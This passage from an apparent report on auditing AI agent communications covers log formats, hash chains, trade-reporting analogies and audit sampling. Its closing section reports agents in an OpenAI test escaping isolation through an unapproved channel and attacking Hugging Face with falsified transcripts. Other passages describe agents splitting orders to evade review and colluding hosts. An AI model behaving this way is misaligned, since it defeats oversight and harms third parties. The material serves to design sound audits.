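Kühlewind and Birkholz start with a dispute much like one over the pumps. A user asks for a cheap flight, and the user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent. The user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. To find out who made the mistake, an auditor needs records from all three agents with a common reference number. The auditing service signs the records and registers them in a transparency log. As a cheaper alternative, each agent can keep its own store of records and also send them to the other agent's store. The buyer and the supplier could do this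 without hiring anyone, but would have to trust each other more. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge in the draft that their approach can't deal with operators who collude across all the roles.

Sharif's draft is the easiest to put into practice, because it already defines every field. It requires an agent's refusal or referral to a human to be logged before the action would have happened, so nobody can invent a safety check afterwards. However, the format prohibits raw inputs and outputs and stores their hashes instead. An auditor of the pump order would see that the supplier's agent called a tool and got a reply, but would need a separate store to read the call or the reply. If that store is gone, the auditor can use the hashes to check a copy that someone else has kept, but can't recover the text from the log.

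Sharif's method of deleting records also has a weakness. The firm replaces the record with a marker that contains the original's hash, and checking programs accept the break in the chain. Because nothing in the chain protects the marker, an employee could remove the message about the 80 refurbished pumps and cite privacy law as the reason. Even a session hash stored elsewhere would still match. *aiAuthZ* handles this better by recording each deletion as a new entry in the chain, which at least shows when it happened.

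In Hood's design, an agent can't forge its own history because only the platform can add entries. But the five required kinds of entry only show that an agent was created, suspended, reinstated, retired or revoked. They could show that the buyer's agent was suspended when it ordered the pumps, but they wouldn't record the order. The platform writes, signs and stores every entry, so it could backdate entries or show different versions of the log to different readers. Hood leaves the rules for witnesses to a later version.

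The draft also contains a circular step that cannot be implemented as written. An agent's identifier is the hash of a founding document that must include the log's receipt, but the log can issue that receipt only for an entry that already contains the identifier.

For the pump order, a sensible combination would be records in something like Sharif's format, a separate service that signs them as Kühlewind and Birkholz propose, and a transparency log that follows Birkholz and colleagues. At Sharif's estimate of two milliseconds per record, signing a million records a day would take only about 33 minutes of computing. A contract that refers to one of the drafts should name the version and include a copy, because the next version may be different.

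### What an unaltered record can still hide

If a supplier reports that 500 pumps have shipped when only 460 have, the report is still false even if the supplier signs it, chains it and registers it in a public log with three witnesses. Birkholz and colleagues state that registering a statement proves only who issued it. The transcripts from the Hugging Face hack contained falsified entries, and sealing them would have preserved the false entries just as well as the true ones.

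Sealing makes some lies harder, because an agent that has to seal its report immediately must choose a version before it knows which one will be convenient. If the supplier learns a week later that the buyer has counted the pumps, it can add a correction but can't replace the original report.

Cryptography also can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. An unbroken hash chain shows that its records are in their original order, but someone can easily build one that looks complete from only half the messages. Birkholz and colleagues warn that issuers may register only some of their statements. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* notes that an agent's actions may leave no record outside its own log. If the software that writes that log omits or invents a message, a hash chain can't expose the error, because the software hashes the false version from the start.

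The same paper describes a fictional firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's signed and chained log contains a user's confirmation for an email to a press address, and the mail gateway delivered the email. But the server that issues permissions has no record of a permission for that email, so the firm's statement is false. For another email, the firm lost the server's log for the relevant hour while moving its storage, so an auditor can't determine whether a person approved it.

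Finally, a seal has no effect on whether people can understand a record. "Packing r7 as before" hashes as well as any other sentence.

### Receipts, numbers and outside recorders

A receipt signed by the receiver helps detect later changes by the sender. When the supplier's offer arrives, the buyer's agent signs a receipt containing the offer's hash and the time, and sends it back. If the supplier's employee later changes the 39 in the offer to 45, the offer no longer matches the hash in the receipt, and the employee can't forge a new receipt without the buyer's key. The receipt also stops the buyer from denying that the offer arrived, though it doesn't show that the buyer agreed to it. The buyer's agent may refuse to sign, so the supplier's agent should wait for the receipt before it reserves any pumps.

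Numbering messages lets an auditor detect deletions from the middle of an exchange. If the auditor finds messages 1, 2 and 4 from the supplier's agent, message 3 is missing. The numbering should begin at first contact rather than when a task opens, because A2A allows an agent to leave earlier messages out of a task's history. An auditor would then see that the history of the pump order begins with message 3 and ask for the first two, which are the ones where the supplier's agent mentioned the refurbished pumps.

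Numbering alone doesn't show whether messages are missing from the end of a log, and a supplier that rewrites its whole log can renumber the messages. Both problems become much smaller if every message also gives the number of the last one received from the other side, because the buyer's copy then shows how far the supplier's numbering had reached. Messages sent over another channel have no numbers, so this method doesn't detect them.

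Recording outside the agent's reach can expose entries that the agent's own software left out or invented. *Hearsay* (2026) describes a separate process that keeps a ledger of every request an agent's harness sends to the model and every reply. The process chains the rows and gets a timestamp for the latest one from a public service. A program then compares the harness's own record with the ledger. Anything missing from the harness's record is an omission, and anything that appears only there is a fabrication or a rewrite. Each record format needs one rule of 15 to 26 lines to split the record into comparable pieces, plus a short list of exceptions for text that the harness may legitimately add.

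The comparison has to be automatic, because people and models who read the ledger may not spot the differences. In *Hearsay*, readers who had the ledger answered questions no better than readers without it. Most of what they cited from it was the agent's own words, and a ledger row proves only that the agent produced them. The ledger would also have no record of a second model that the harness reached over another connection.

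None of these measures would reveal the 40 missing pumps. An auditor would need a record from someone who counted them, such as the haulier or the buyer's warehouse in Hamburg, much as regulators require both parties to a trade to report it. To clarify "r7", each record could include a hash of the glossary and the format document in force at the time. If the firm keeps both documents, an auditor can then look up what "r7" meant on the day of the order and prove that nobody has rewritten the definition since.

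## What trade reporting shows about records kept by many parties

Financial regulators often have to work out what happened from the records of competing firms that sometimes have reasons to lie. They now require brokers, exchanges and banks to report the same trades separately, in formats that programs can read and compare. A buyer and a supplier could report their agents' deals the same way, and experience in financial markets gives a fair idea of what that would catch and what it would cost.

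### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell almost 1,000 points below the previous day's close, then regained much of the loss within about 20 minutes. Staff at the two federal market regulators published their full account almost five months later, on 30 September. FINRA (2026), the organization that oversees US brokers, wrote in a June letter to one of those regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), that the data available in 2010 was not enough to rebuild the order books accurately. An order book lists the offers to buy and sell that are waiting at a trading venue.

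The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes the main sources across which trading evidence was scattered. For decades, regulators sent brokers questionnaires on blue paper. The electronic version, which is still in use, covers only completed trades. This is a serious gap for investigating spoofing, in which a trader misleads others about demand by placing orders and cancelling them before they go through. Two other systems recorded orders, one for shares and one for options, but neither covered every market. To combine the sources, staff had to convert them to one format and then find a field they had in common. If there was none, they had to link the records by hand or give up.

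The SEC proposed a single audit trail 20 days after the crash. It adopted the rule in 2012 and approved a detailed plan in 2016. The exchanges and FINRA declared the system complete in July 2024. Two firms that want to compare their agents' records can move much faster, but they face the same problem if they wait for a dispute to agree on a common identifier.

### One order through the audit trail

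The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) collects a report whenever a US broker or exchange receives, forwards, executes, changes or cancels an order for shares or options. Suppose an investor asks Broker A to buy 1,000 shares. Broker A forwards the order to Broker B, which sends it to an exchange. The reports could look like this, with invented numbers:

| Time | Reported by | Event | Reporter's own number | Number shared with the other side |
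|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00.000 | Broker A | Receives the investor's order | A17 | None |
| 10:00:00.040 | Broker A | Sends it to Broker B | A17 | R52 |
| 10:00:00.055 | Broker B | Receives it from Broker A | B88 | R52 |
| 10:00:00.070 | Broker B | Sends it to the exchange | B88 | R91 |
| 10:00:00.075 | Exchange | Receives it from Broker B | X31 | R91 |
| 10:00:00.076 | Exchange | Executes it in full | X31 | None |

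FINRA CAT, the FINRA subsidiary that runs the system, connects A17 to B88 because both brokers reported R52, and connects B88 to X31 through R91. It then gives the chain one identifier. The plan for the system calls this a daisy chain. Each firm only has to agree on a number with the next one, so Broker A doesn't need to know that the order went to an exchange, and the exchange doesn't need to know about Broker A. The supplier's parent numbers connected the lorry to the pump order in much the same way, but inside one company.

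Now suppose Broker B reports R25 by mistake. Each report is valid by itself, but the two no longer match, so the order Broker A sent has no recorded recipient and the order Broker B received has no recorded sender. The mistake is easy to notice because both sides report the handover. The firms then have a fixed time to correct it. For an order placed on a Monday, the deadlines in Eastern time are as follows.

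| Deadline | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, 8 a.m. | Brokers and exchanges report Monday's events |
| Tuesday, noon | FINRA CAT completes its first checks and returns the errors |
| Wednesday, 8 a.m. | Regulators can use the raw data |
| Thursday, 8 a.m. | Brokers and exchanges send corrections |
| The following Tuesday, 8 a.m. | Regulators can use the corrected and linked data |

Few reports turn out to be wrong. CAT NMS Plan's *Monthly CAT Update Newsletter* (2026) gives error rates for June of 0.1789% for shares and 0.2010% for options. The rate is brokers' errors divided by records processed. The rates vary considerably. In March, they were 0.4606% for shares and 0.1420% for options. At June's rate for shares, a company whose agents sent a million reports a day would have about 1,800 errors to correct each day.

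CAT NMS Plan's *Monthly CAT Update* (2026) has separate columns for late reports, rejected reports, broken links within a firm and broken links between firms, because one overall rate would reveal little about what went wrong. It divides broken links between firms into orders sent and orders received. Two companies with trading agents should copy this breakdown. A rejected report usually comes from a formatting fault in somebody's software, but a broken link between the companies may mean that one of them is missing a message.

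The rates include only errors that the checks can find. If the investor asked for 10,000 shares and Broker A recorded and forwarded 1,000, every number would link correctly.

### How closely clocks have to agree

In the example, Broker B received the order 15 milliseconds after Broker A sent it. Suppose Broker A's clock is 50 milliseconds fast and Broker B's is 50 milliseconds slow. The reports would then show Broker B receiving the order 85 milliseconds before Broker A sent it. More generally, if every clock is within δ of the official time, timestamps can't establish the order of two events at different firms that are less than 2δ apart.

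Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) sets out the limits in an SEC proposal from November. The European limits are much stricter for fast trading. They took effect in 2018 with MiFID II, the European Union's main securities trading law.

| Rules | Type of clock | Furthest from official time | Furthest from each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC proposal | Most business clocks | 50 milliseconds | 100 milliseconds |
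| SEC proposal | Clocks used only for manual orders and allocation reports | 1 second | 2 seconds |
| MiFID II | High-frequency algorithmic trading | 0.1 milliseconds | 0.2 milliseconds |
| MiFID II | Most other electronic trading | 1 millisecond | 2 milliseconds |
| MiFID II | Trading by voice | 1 second | 2 seconds |

A shared number such as R52 shows which event came first even when the clocks are wrong, because nobody can receive an order before someone has sent it. Accurate clocks matter when no message connects two events, such as a broker buying shares for itself and executing a large customer order. If the broker bought its shares just before executing the customer's order, it may have been exploiting what it knew.

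For most agents, a clock accurate to within one second is enough. The supplier's transport manager withdrew the delivery subagent's permission three seconds before the subagent booked the lorry. An auditor could be sure that the withdrawal came first if the two clocks were each within a second of the official time, but not if each might be two seconds out. The SEC's proposal would also require firms to check their clocks before the market opens and again during the day, and to keep the results for at least three years. Agents' operators need a similar log, because a timestamp is weak evidence if nobody can show two years later that the clock was right.

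### Europe's reports from both sides

Under MiFID II and the regulation that accompanies it, an investment firm has to report each trade to its national regulator by the end of the next working day. The 2018 rules list 65 fields for the report. One field identifies the person or algorithm within the firm that decided on the investment, and another identifies the person or algorithm that executed it. The firm remains responsible for the trade in either case. A report on the pump order could likewise name the buyer as the responsible company and, in a separate field, the agent that agreed to the price.

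The European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR) covers derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. It generally requires both parties to report each contract to a trade repository, a company that collects such reports. The repository first looks for two reports about the same contract (pairing), then compares them field by field (matching). Two reports can pair without matching if the parties agree that they made a contract but disagree about its terms.

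Pairing depends on a unique trade identifier that appears in both reports. The identifier can have up to 52 characters and starts with the 20-character code of the legal entity that created it, so two firms can't produce the same one by accident. The rules also determine which party creates it. Otherwise, each party might create its own, and the repository would hold two unpaired reports about one contract.

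Firms dislike doing all this twice. At a conference held by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), they complained about duplicate and ambiguous requirements (Clancy, 2025, *Derivatives industry blasts EU reporting framework*). Regulators want simpler reporting but need the trade data (Wilkes, 2025, *Reporting overhaul*). ESMA has since planned to merge three reporting regimes, but critics expect little benefit and argue that the plan won't fit with single-sided reporting, where only one party would report each trade (Wilkes, 2026, *Report once*). ESMA has instead proposed delegated reporting, where one party can report for the other, though the industry may still get single-sided reporting (Wilkes, 2026, *Lifeline keeps Europe’s hopes afloat for single-sided reporting*).

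Both ideas save work but weaken the comparison. If a bank produces its own report and its customer's report from the same database, the two will always match, even when the database is wrong. EMIR already allows this for some contracts between banks and smaller companies, where the bank has reported for both since 2020.

In April, the SEC also asked whether reports from only one side would be less accurate. One group of trading firms wants to stop reporting the orders they send to exchanges, since the exchanges report them too. This would usually be harmless, but if Broker B sent an order that never reached the exchange, only Broker B's report could show that it was lost.

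### The pump order reported twice

Suppose the buyer and the supplier each report the pump order to a collector that neither of them controls, such as an accounting firm.

| Field | Buyer's report | Supplier's report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared order number | 0417 | 0417 | The reports pair |
| Item | P20 | P20 | Match |
| Quantity | 500 | 500 | Match |
| Price per pump | 39.00 euros | 39.00 euros | Match |
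| Refurbished pumps allowed | 0 | 80 | No match |
| Deliver by | 14 May 2027 | 14 May 2027 | Match |

The collector's program sends the difference to both companies the next morning. Their staff compare the two sets of messages and find that the buyer's agent accepted 80 refurbished pumps before the supplier's agent opened the task. The buyer's software had copied only the messages inside the task. Nothing has left the warehouse yet, so the companies can still change the order or the price.

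Accountants call this kind of comparison reconciliation. It showed where the companies disagreed, but the staff needed the messages to find out who was right. It also worked only because the format had a field for refurbished pumps, without which the two reports would have matched.

It works best when the two parties make different mistakes. Suppose each company's software gets some field wrong in 1% of orders, and the mistakes are independent. About

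2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 1.98%

of orders will then have one correct report and one wrong one, or 495 of the day's 25,000. At five minutes each, checking them takes about 41 hours of work, enough to keep five people busy all day. Both reports will be wrong in only two or three orders, and even those will usually differ.

Agents' mistakes may not be independent, because two agents that run on the same model can misread the same awkward sentence in the same way. If this happens in 0.2% of orders, 50 orders a day will have two matching false reports. Even if the companies eliminated every independent mistake and every pair of reports matched, these 50 orders would still be misreported. An auditor would have to compare about 1,500 matching orders with the delivery records to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

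Matching reports can also be false without any misreading. Suppose a supplier falsely reports that it shipped 500 pumps, and the buyer's agent copies that figure into its own report. The collector sees two companies in agreement, although nobody at the buyer has counted the pumps. The buyer's report should use its warehouse's count instead.

Collusion is harder to deal with. Suppose an attacker controls both agents and has them report 39 euros per pump while the buyer actually pays 41. The reports match, but the buyer's bank statement shows a payment of 20,500 euros instead of 19,500. The bank's record is useful because the bank had no part in the scheme and recorded the payment for its own purposes. On a stock market, the exchange often keeps this kind of independent record of trades between two brokers. But two traders can still arrange a sham trade and report it accurately, so regulators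 also run surveillance programs that look for suspicious patterns.

### The bill for collecting everything

In 2016 the SEC expected the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) to cost about $55.8 million a year, and the plan anticipated 58 billion records a day. In 2024 the system took in 154 trillion events, or about 611 billion per trading day. The exchanges and FINRA first set the 2025 budget at $248 million. Randall (2026) reports in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said costs had "ballooned beyond belief".

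After several rounds of savings, the budget for 2026 is about $156 million, or roughly one dollar per million events if the volume is no lower than in 2024. A company reporting a million agent messages a day would pay more than a dollar a day, because a small collector has to spread its fixed costs over far fewer records. The budget also leaves out what brokers spend on preparing and correcting their reports. In the pump example, the five people who check differences would cost far more than the computers.

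According to the SEC's release, brokers and trading firms also called the database unnecessarily large and asked for one that contains only essential data. Some of the cuts support their view. *SEC Approves CAT NMS Plan Amendments to Reduce Costs* explains that FINRA CAT used to link each day's orders provisionally by noon the next day and now does so only when a regulator asks. This should save $2 million to $3 million a year. The operators may also delete most data after three years and options market makers' quotes after six months.

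FINRA replies that it uses the data to detect market manipulation and insider trading and to check whether brokers get customers the best available price. It also uses the data to decide which firms to examine and what to look for, so it has to request less from the firms. These are good reasons to keep an audit trail, though they don't justify every record in it. FINRA also has an interest in the outcome, since its subsidiary runs the system.

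### Who pays and who decides

The dispute over paying for the Consolidated Audit Trail has gone to court twice. On 25 July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's 2023 funding order as arbitrary but left the system in place, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). The main fault was that the order let exchanges pass their share of the cost on to brokers without enough justification, as *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* explains. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) approved a replacement on 16 March 2026. The replacement divides the system's cost for each trade equally among the exchange or FINRA, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker, and brokers' fees end in March 2028. The American Securities Association and the trading firm Citadel Securities have challenged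 that order too, with support from the Cato Institute (2026).

The voting rules made agreement harder. FINRA complains that four groups of affiliated exchanges have 21 of the 28 votes. Important decisions need 19 votes, so as few as two groups can block them. FINRA has one vote, although it oversees the more than 40% of share trading that takes place outside exchanges. On 20 November the SEC proposed to take over the system and pay for it with money from Congress. Brokers and exchanges would report much the same data as before. FINRA had asked for such a change, as had the brokers' association SIFMA in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*. The public can comment until 25 January 2027.

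A group of companies that sets up a shared collector for agents' messages could run into similar trouble. If each company has one vote but one of them sends 90% of the messages, the others will pay for storage they can't limit. Charging by the number of messages would be fairer, but it would give companies a reason to report less. A fixed fee per agent plus a charge for late corrections would avoid most of that problem.

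### Names, addresses and a tempting target

The American Securities Association has called the CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" that exposes people to government surveillance and foreign hackers. Randall (2026) reports in *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT of retail investor* that the association felt vindicated when case files leaked from the SEC. Those files were not from the CAT, but the leak shows that a regulator can lose data.

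The SEC had already removed names, addresses and years of birth from the system's requirements by then. The system now identifies each customer with a code. The broker transforms the customer's social security number into another value and sends only this value to a separate, isolated database, which transforms it again to produce the code. Regulators can use the code to follow one customer's trades at several brokers without knowing who the customer is. If they need a name, they have to ask the broker.

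A foreign customer may show different identity documents to different brokers and receive several codes, so one person's trading looks like the work of several people. Requesting the missing names also takes time, and the older blue-sheet system gives brokers ten business days to answer.

Companies can protect themselves further, because the collector can compare their reports without reading them. Suppose the buyer and the supplier share a secret key and use it to hash each field before reporting it. The collector can still see that the hashes for refurbished pumps differ, but it learns neither number, and an intruder would learn no prices. However, both companies must write every value in exactly the same form, since 39 and 39.00 have different hashes. The collector also can't tell a difference of one cent from a difference of 1,000 euros, or check whether an order exceeds 15,000 euros.

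### What companies can copy for their agents

The most useful idea is a shared number for every handover, which should also be able to link one task to several others. Brokers often combine several customers' orders into one, and the CAT has to connect the combined order to all of them. This has been difficult enough that the SEC has granted temporary relief from some of the requirements. Agents will also combine tasks. If the supplier's lorry carries pumps for three customers, its booking needs links to three parent tasks, and a log that can record only one parent will lose the other two.

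Reports should come directly from the messages. FINRA CAT accepts several formats and has to convert them, which the SEC's staff say causes problems later. Two industry groups have suggested that reporting from both sides might have worked better if brokers had taken the data from the software that sends their FIX messages, rather than from internal records created afterwards. Similarly, the buyer's report should come from the order as the buyer's agent sent it, since an entry in the accounts may already contain someone's interpretation.

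The deadline for correcting a report should depend on how soon someone will act on it. Three days is reasonable for a regulator who studies the data a week later. But the buyer and the supplier need to settle a difference before the lorry leaves, so their systems should hold the delivery until the two reports match. The log should keep the original report alongside the correction.

The collector should be independent of both sides. *Guardrails Between Agents* tested this with simulated agents from three organizations, one of which hosted the central record. No crimes occurred when the host was honest, but when it cheated, it let its own agents commit 71 crimes, rejected all 42 complaints against them, and upheld all 55 of its false reports against innocent agents. The same cheating led to no crimes or false convictions in ten runs when the organizations shared a record that each checked for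 itself. This perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers designed much of the technology they tested and the agents had no way to attack it. The danger of a dishonest host is still real, and a large supplier that offers to keep the records for all its customers would have the same opportunity to cheat.

In another experiment, signing every action without enforcing any rules left crime as high as before. A collector that finds 495 differences a day does little good if nobody has to resolve them. The SEC and FINRA can punish a broker that reports badly, but two private companies have to write the consequences into their contract, for example by making payment depend on matching reports.

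### Where agents differ from brokers

FINRA oversees only about 3,200 brokerage firms, and each has a legal identity and a licence it can lose. Anyone can start a thousand AI agents and shut them down within hours, so an identifier for the agent alone is of little use to someone seeking compensation. Each report has to name a company or person responsible for the agent, as European trade reports do for algorithms.

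Trades also come in a limited number of types. A share order has a side (buy or sell), a quantity, a price and a few conditions, yet regulators needed years to specify how to report it. Brokers and market makers on exchange floors still give some orders and quotes aloud, and the SEC has exempted them from reporting these until July 2030. Some in the industry had estimated the cost of reporting them by assuming that every floor participant would hire a full-time employee just for that task, although the SEC thought there were cheaper ways.

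Unlike trades, conversations between agents are easy to record because they are already text, but two accounts of the same conversation are hard to compare. For example, a buyer's agent might ask a supplier's agent to find out why some pumps fail in salt water. Both companies can report the task number, the time, the final state and a hash of the finished report. Matching hashes show that they have the same document. But the final state will be "completed" in both logs even if the buyer wanted a tested explanation and the supplier delivered a guess.

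A language model could compare the two companies' descriptions of their agreement and flag those that seem to differ, but it would produce false alarms and might repeat the agents' misunderstandings. For open-ended work, it is more practical to reconcile the envelope of every message and the few terms that create obligations, such as the fee, the deadline and the test the result must pass. If the buyer and the supplier had each recorded "works for 1,000 hours in salt water" as that test before the work began, they would at least agree on what the supplier's agent still had to show.

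## Finding what matters when nobody can read everything

Comparing two companies' records shows where they disagree, but agents can also cause harm in orders where every field matches. People have to read messages to find those cases, and a firm with ten readers has to choose which 12,000 of a day's million messages they will read.

### What a random sample can find

The simplest approach is to draw messages at random. If a share p of all messages is harmful and an auditor reads n of them, the chance of finding at least one harmful message is

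1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

Here 1 − p is the chance that a single message is harmless, and raising it to the power n gives the chance that all n messages are harmless. Suppose one message in 10,000 is harmful, perhaps because an agent waives a warranty without permission. Then a million messages sent in a day would include about 100 harmful ones.

| Messages read | Chance of finding at least one | Working days for one reader |
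|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 8 |
| 30,000 | 95% | 25 |
| 46,000 | 99% | 38 |

Even an auditor who reads 30,000 messages will find only about three of the 100 on average. That is enough to show the problem exists, but the firm then has to look for the rest another way, such as by searching for every message that mentions a warranty.

If an auditor reads a random sample of n messages and finds none harmful, they can be 95% confident only that less than about 3/n of all the messages are harmful. For a sample of 1,000 the limit is 0.3%, so a day's traffic of one million messages could still include about 3,000 harmful ones. An audit report that says a sample contained no harmful messages should also give this limit.

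The formula also assumes that the auditor recognizes every harmful message. An auditor who recognizes only half of them must read about 60,000 messages for a 95% chance of finding one. Few people would question "80 refurbished, all checked" if the agents had gradually changed what they mean by "checked".

A message often makes sense only alongside the rest of its order, so an auditor may prefer to sample whole orders. If the 100 harmful messages are in 100 different orders, one order in 250 contains one, and reading about 750 orders gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. At 40 messages per order, that is 30,000 messages, the same number as when sampling single messages, but the auditor sees each one in context. If the harmful messages are all in ten orders, the auditor has to read about 7,500 orders, or 300,000 messages, for the same chance. Sampling single messages would still take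 only 30,000, but it fails if no message looks harmful on its own, as when an attacker splits the work among several agents. A reasonable compromise is to sample single messages and read the whole order whenever one looks odd.

### Reading more where the risk is higher

Auditors are much more likely to find harmful messages if they know where to look. The pump buyer might prioritize orders above 15,000 euros, new suppliers, orders with free-text remarks and tasks with no recorded approval. Suppose 20,000 of the day's messages meet at least one of these conditions, and 60 of the 100 harmful messages are among them. Reading 1,000 messages drawn at random from this group gives a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful message, compared with 9.5% for 1,000 drawn from all the day's messages.

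The other 40 harmful messages are spread among 980,000 that nobody has marked as risky. If the firm reads only the risky group, it will never find them. The conditions also reflect problems somebody has already thought of. An agent that learns to avoid review, or an attacker who controls an agent, can split a large order into two of 14,900 euros each.

The firm also needs random sampling to find out how common harm is. If three of the 1,000 risky messages are harmful, a manager might conclude that 0.3% of all messages are harmful, which is 30 times the true figure. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate, and it can reveal a kind of harm that should be added to the list of conditions.

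A firm that reads 1,000 messages a day could draw 800 from the risky group and 200 at random from the whole log. After 150 days, the random draws add up to 30,000 messages, enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one case of a problem that affects one message in 10,000, if the problem lasts the whole time. The firm should make each random draw only after sending the log's latest hash to an outsider, so that nobody can alter the chosen messages unnoticed.

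### Screens and false alarms

Software can examine all million messages and flag suspicious ones for people to read. Two figures describe such a screen. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of harmful messages that it flags, and its false alarm rate, f, is the share of harmless messages that it flags. The share of flagged messages that are really harmful is

s × p / [ s × p + f × (1 − p) ]

A screen that seems accurate can still produce mostly false alarms when the base rate, the share of messages that are harmful, is low. A screen with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false alarm rate would flag 90 of the 100 harmful messages in the day's million and about 10,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right.

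| Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Harmful messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

The reviewers' workload depends almost entirely on the false alarm rate, so even perfect sensitivity would hardly change it. If each flag takes five minutes to check, the first screen would keep 105 people busy. Reviewers who dismiss 111 false alarms for every real one may also start to dismiss the real ones.

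Using the screen only on the risky group also helps, because harm is more common there. The same 90% screen would flag 54 of the group's 60 harmful messages and about 200 harmless ones, so about one flag in five would be right. Two or three people could check them all. But this would leave the other 980,000 messages unscreened, so the firm might use a different screen there that raises fewer false alarms but misses more harmful messages.

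Measuring a screen's sensitivity on real traffic is difficult. The first screen in the table lets through ten harmful messages among about 990,000. An auditor would have to read almost 300,000 of those to have a 95% chance of finding even one.

### Alerts in financial markets

Market surveillance teams have worked with low base rates for years. Nasdaq (2019) reported that its team for the US stock market reviewed more than 750,000 alerts a year, or about 3,000 per trading day. The 90% screen in the pump example would produce more than three times as many.

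FERC, the US regulator of wholesale gas and electricity markets, publishes figures on how its analysts handle such alerts. They review the alerts, look into some in depth and refer a few to the investigations division.

| Market and fiscal year | Reviewed first | Examined in depth | Referred for investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas, 2020 | 10,594 alerts | 26 | 5, including electricity |
| Gas, 2025 | 1,780 reviews | 24 | 1 |
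| Electricity, 2025 | 1,920 reviews | 36 | 10 |

In 2020, gas analysts examined one case in depth for every 407 alerts. In 2025, they examined one for every 74 reviews. This doesn't show that the screens improved, because FERC had switched from counting alerts to counting reviews, and a single review may cover several alerts. The number of cases analysts examined in depth barely changed. A referral only starts an investigation, and none of these figures measures how much manipulation the screens missed.

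The stages keep the work manageable. If most alerts take two minutes to dismiss, analysts can spend days on the few that remain. The pump buyer could review in stages too, by having one person compare each flagged message with its order and forward only those that the order doesn't explain.

Many valid alerts are caused by unintentional mistakes, and a firm can often stop a whole group of them by correcting one cause. In *Expanding Rapid Remediation*, Talib, who heads surveillance at FINRA, describes a program in which FINRA tells brokers about problems it has detected so that they can correct them without a formal review. FINRA resolved 602 alerts this way in 2025, and most of the issues were inadvertent. When brokers began reporting trades in foreign government debt, FINRA contacted those whose reports were wrong or late, and the number of alerts fell by 78% within a few months. If half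 of the pump buyer's flags came from one supplier whose software leaves the approval field empty, calling that supplier would save more work than improving the screening.

Bad input can also stop a screen from working. Talib reports that one broker labelled a customer's account as its own and so misreported about 30 million events. This affected several of FINRA's surveillance patterns, which use the type of account to decide which orders to examine. FindKnowDo's *Firm Settles Cboe Charges for Surveillance Data Failures* describes a worse case, in which a trading firm's database failed to process about 480 million records and diverted them to an "Orphan File" that nobody reviewed. The firm's screens never received those trades, so they could not raise alerts about them. The firm paid a $445,312.50 fine.

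From the outside, a screen that receives no data looks the same as one that finds no problems. A firm should therefore count the messages that pass through its gateway each day and compare the total with the number its screen processed. Without this count, investigators have to estimate how much they are missing.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In the summer of 2026, three investigators had to find what mattered in more material than anyone could read. That July, OpenAI tested the hacking ability of tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found an unapproved channel and used it to communicate, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The investigators' report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026),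 describes what the agents did and how hard it was to find out. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety groups.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free AI use and could remove non-public information from their report. They state that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

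OpenAI gave the investigators about 1.2 million entries from the channel, out of a store of about 20 million. They worked with an OpenAI researcher to confirm that the rest did not look like deliberate communication. Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of files, because the agents had split each file into hundreds or thousands of entries. Grouping the fragments left about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages. Including entries that were harder to classify, the investigators put the total at over 70,000 messages and files.

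Grouping had to come before sampling because a random draw of 1,000 raw entries would have contained about 870 file fragments and only about 50 messages. An auditor could have read all 1,000 and reported that sample size, but seen very little of what the agents wrote to each other.

Giving every message equal weight can also mislead. The investigators had an AI model rate, from 1 to 5, how much each message changed what its reader did. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of all messages and files were related to the attack on Hugging Face, compared with about 90% of the very important messages. A firm could use similar ratings to decide which messages people should read, as long as it also picks some at random to check the ratings.

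The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compares their total length to 10,000 novels. At 90,000 words per novel, one person would need 7,500 working days, or about 30 years, to read them all, and three people could have read the equivalent of 24 novels in six days.

### Tracing messages back to their writers

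An investigator who receives a set of transcripts needs to know how much is missing from it. Wijk and colleagues tested this by drawing 100 messages at random from the channel and searching the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. If the transcripts were complete, the search would find an action for every message. The test works because the channel and the transcripts are separate records of the same events, like the buyer's and the supplier's logs.

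The first test showed that the early set of about 285 transcripts was far from complete. Of the 100 messages, 15 concerned the attack, and the investigators found the writers of only three. OpenAI searched in more detail and found the writers of six. With so few messages, finding three out of 15 is consistent with a true share anywhere from 4% to 48%. OpenAI then repeated the test with 2,000 messages, about 300 of which were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of those. The search missed some matches, so the best estimate was that the early set held about 30% of the relevant activity.

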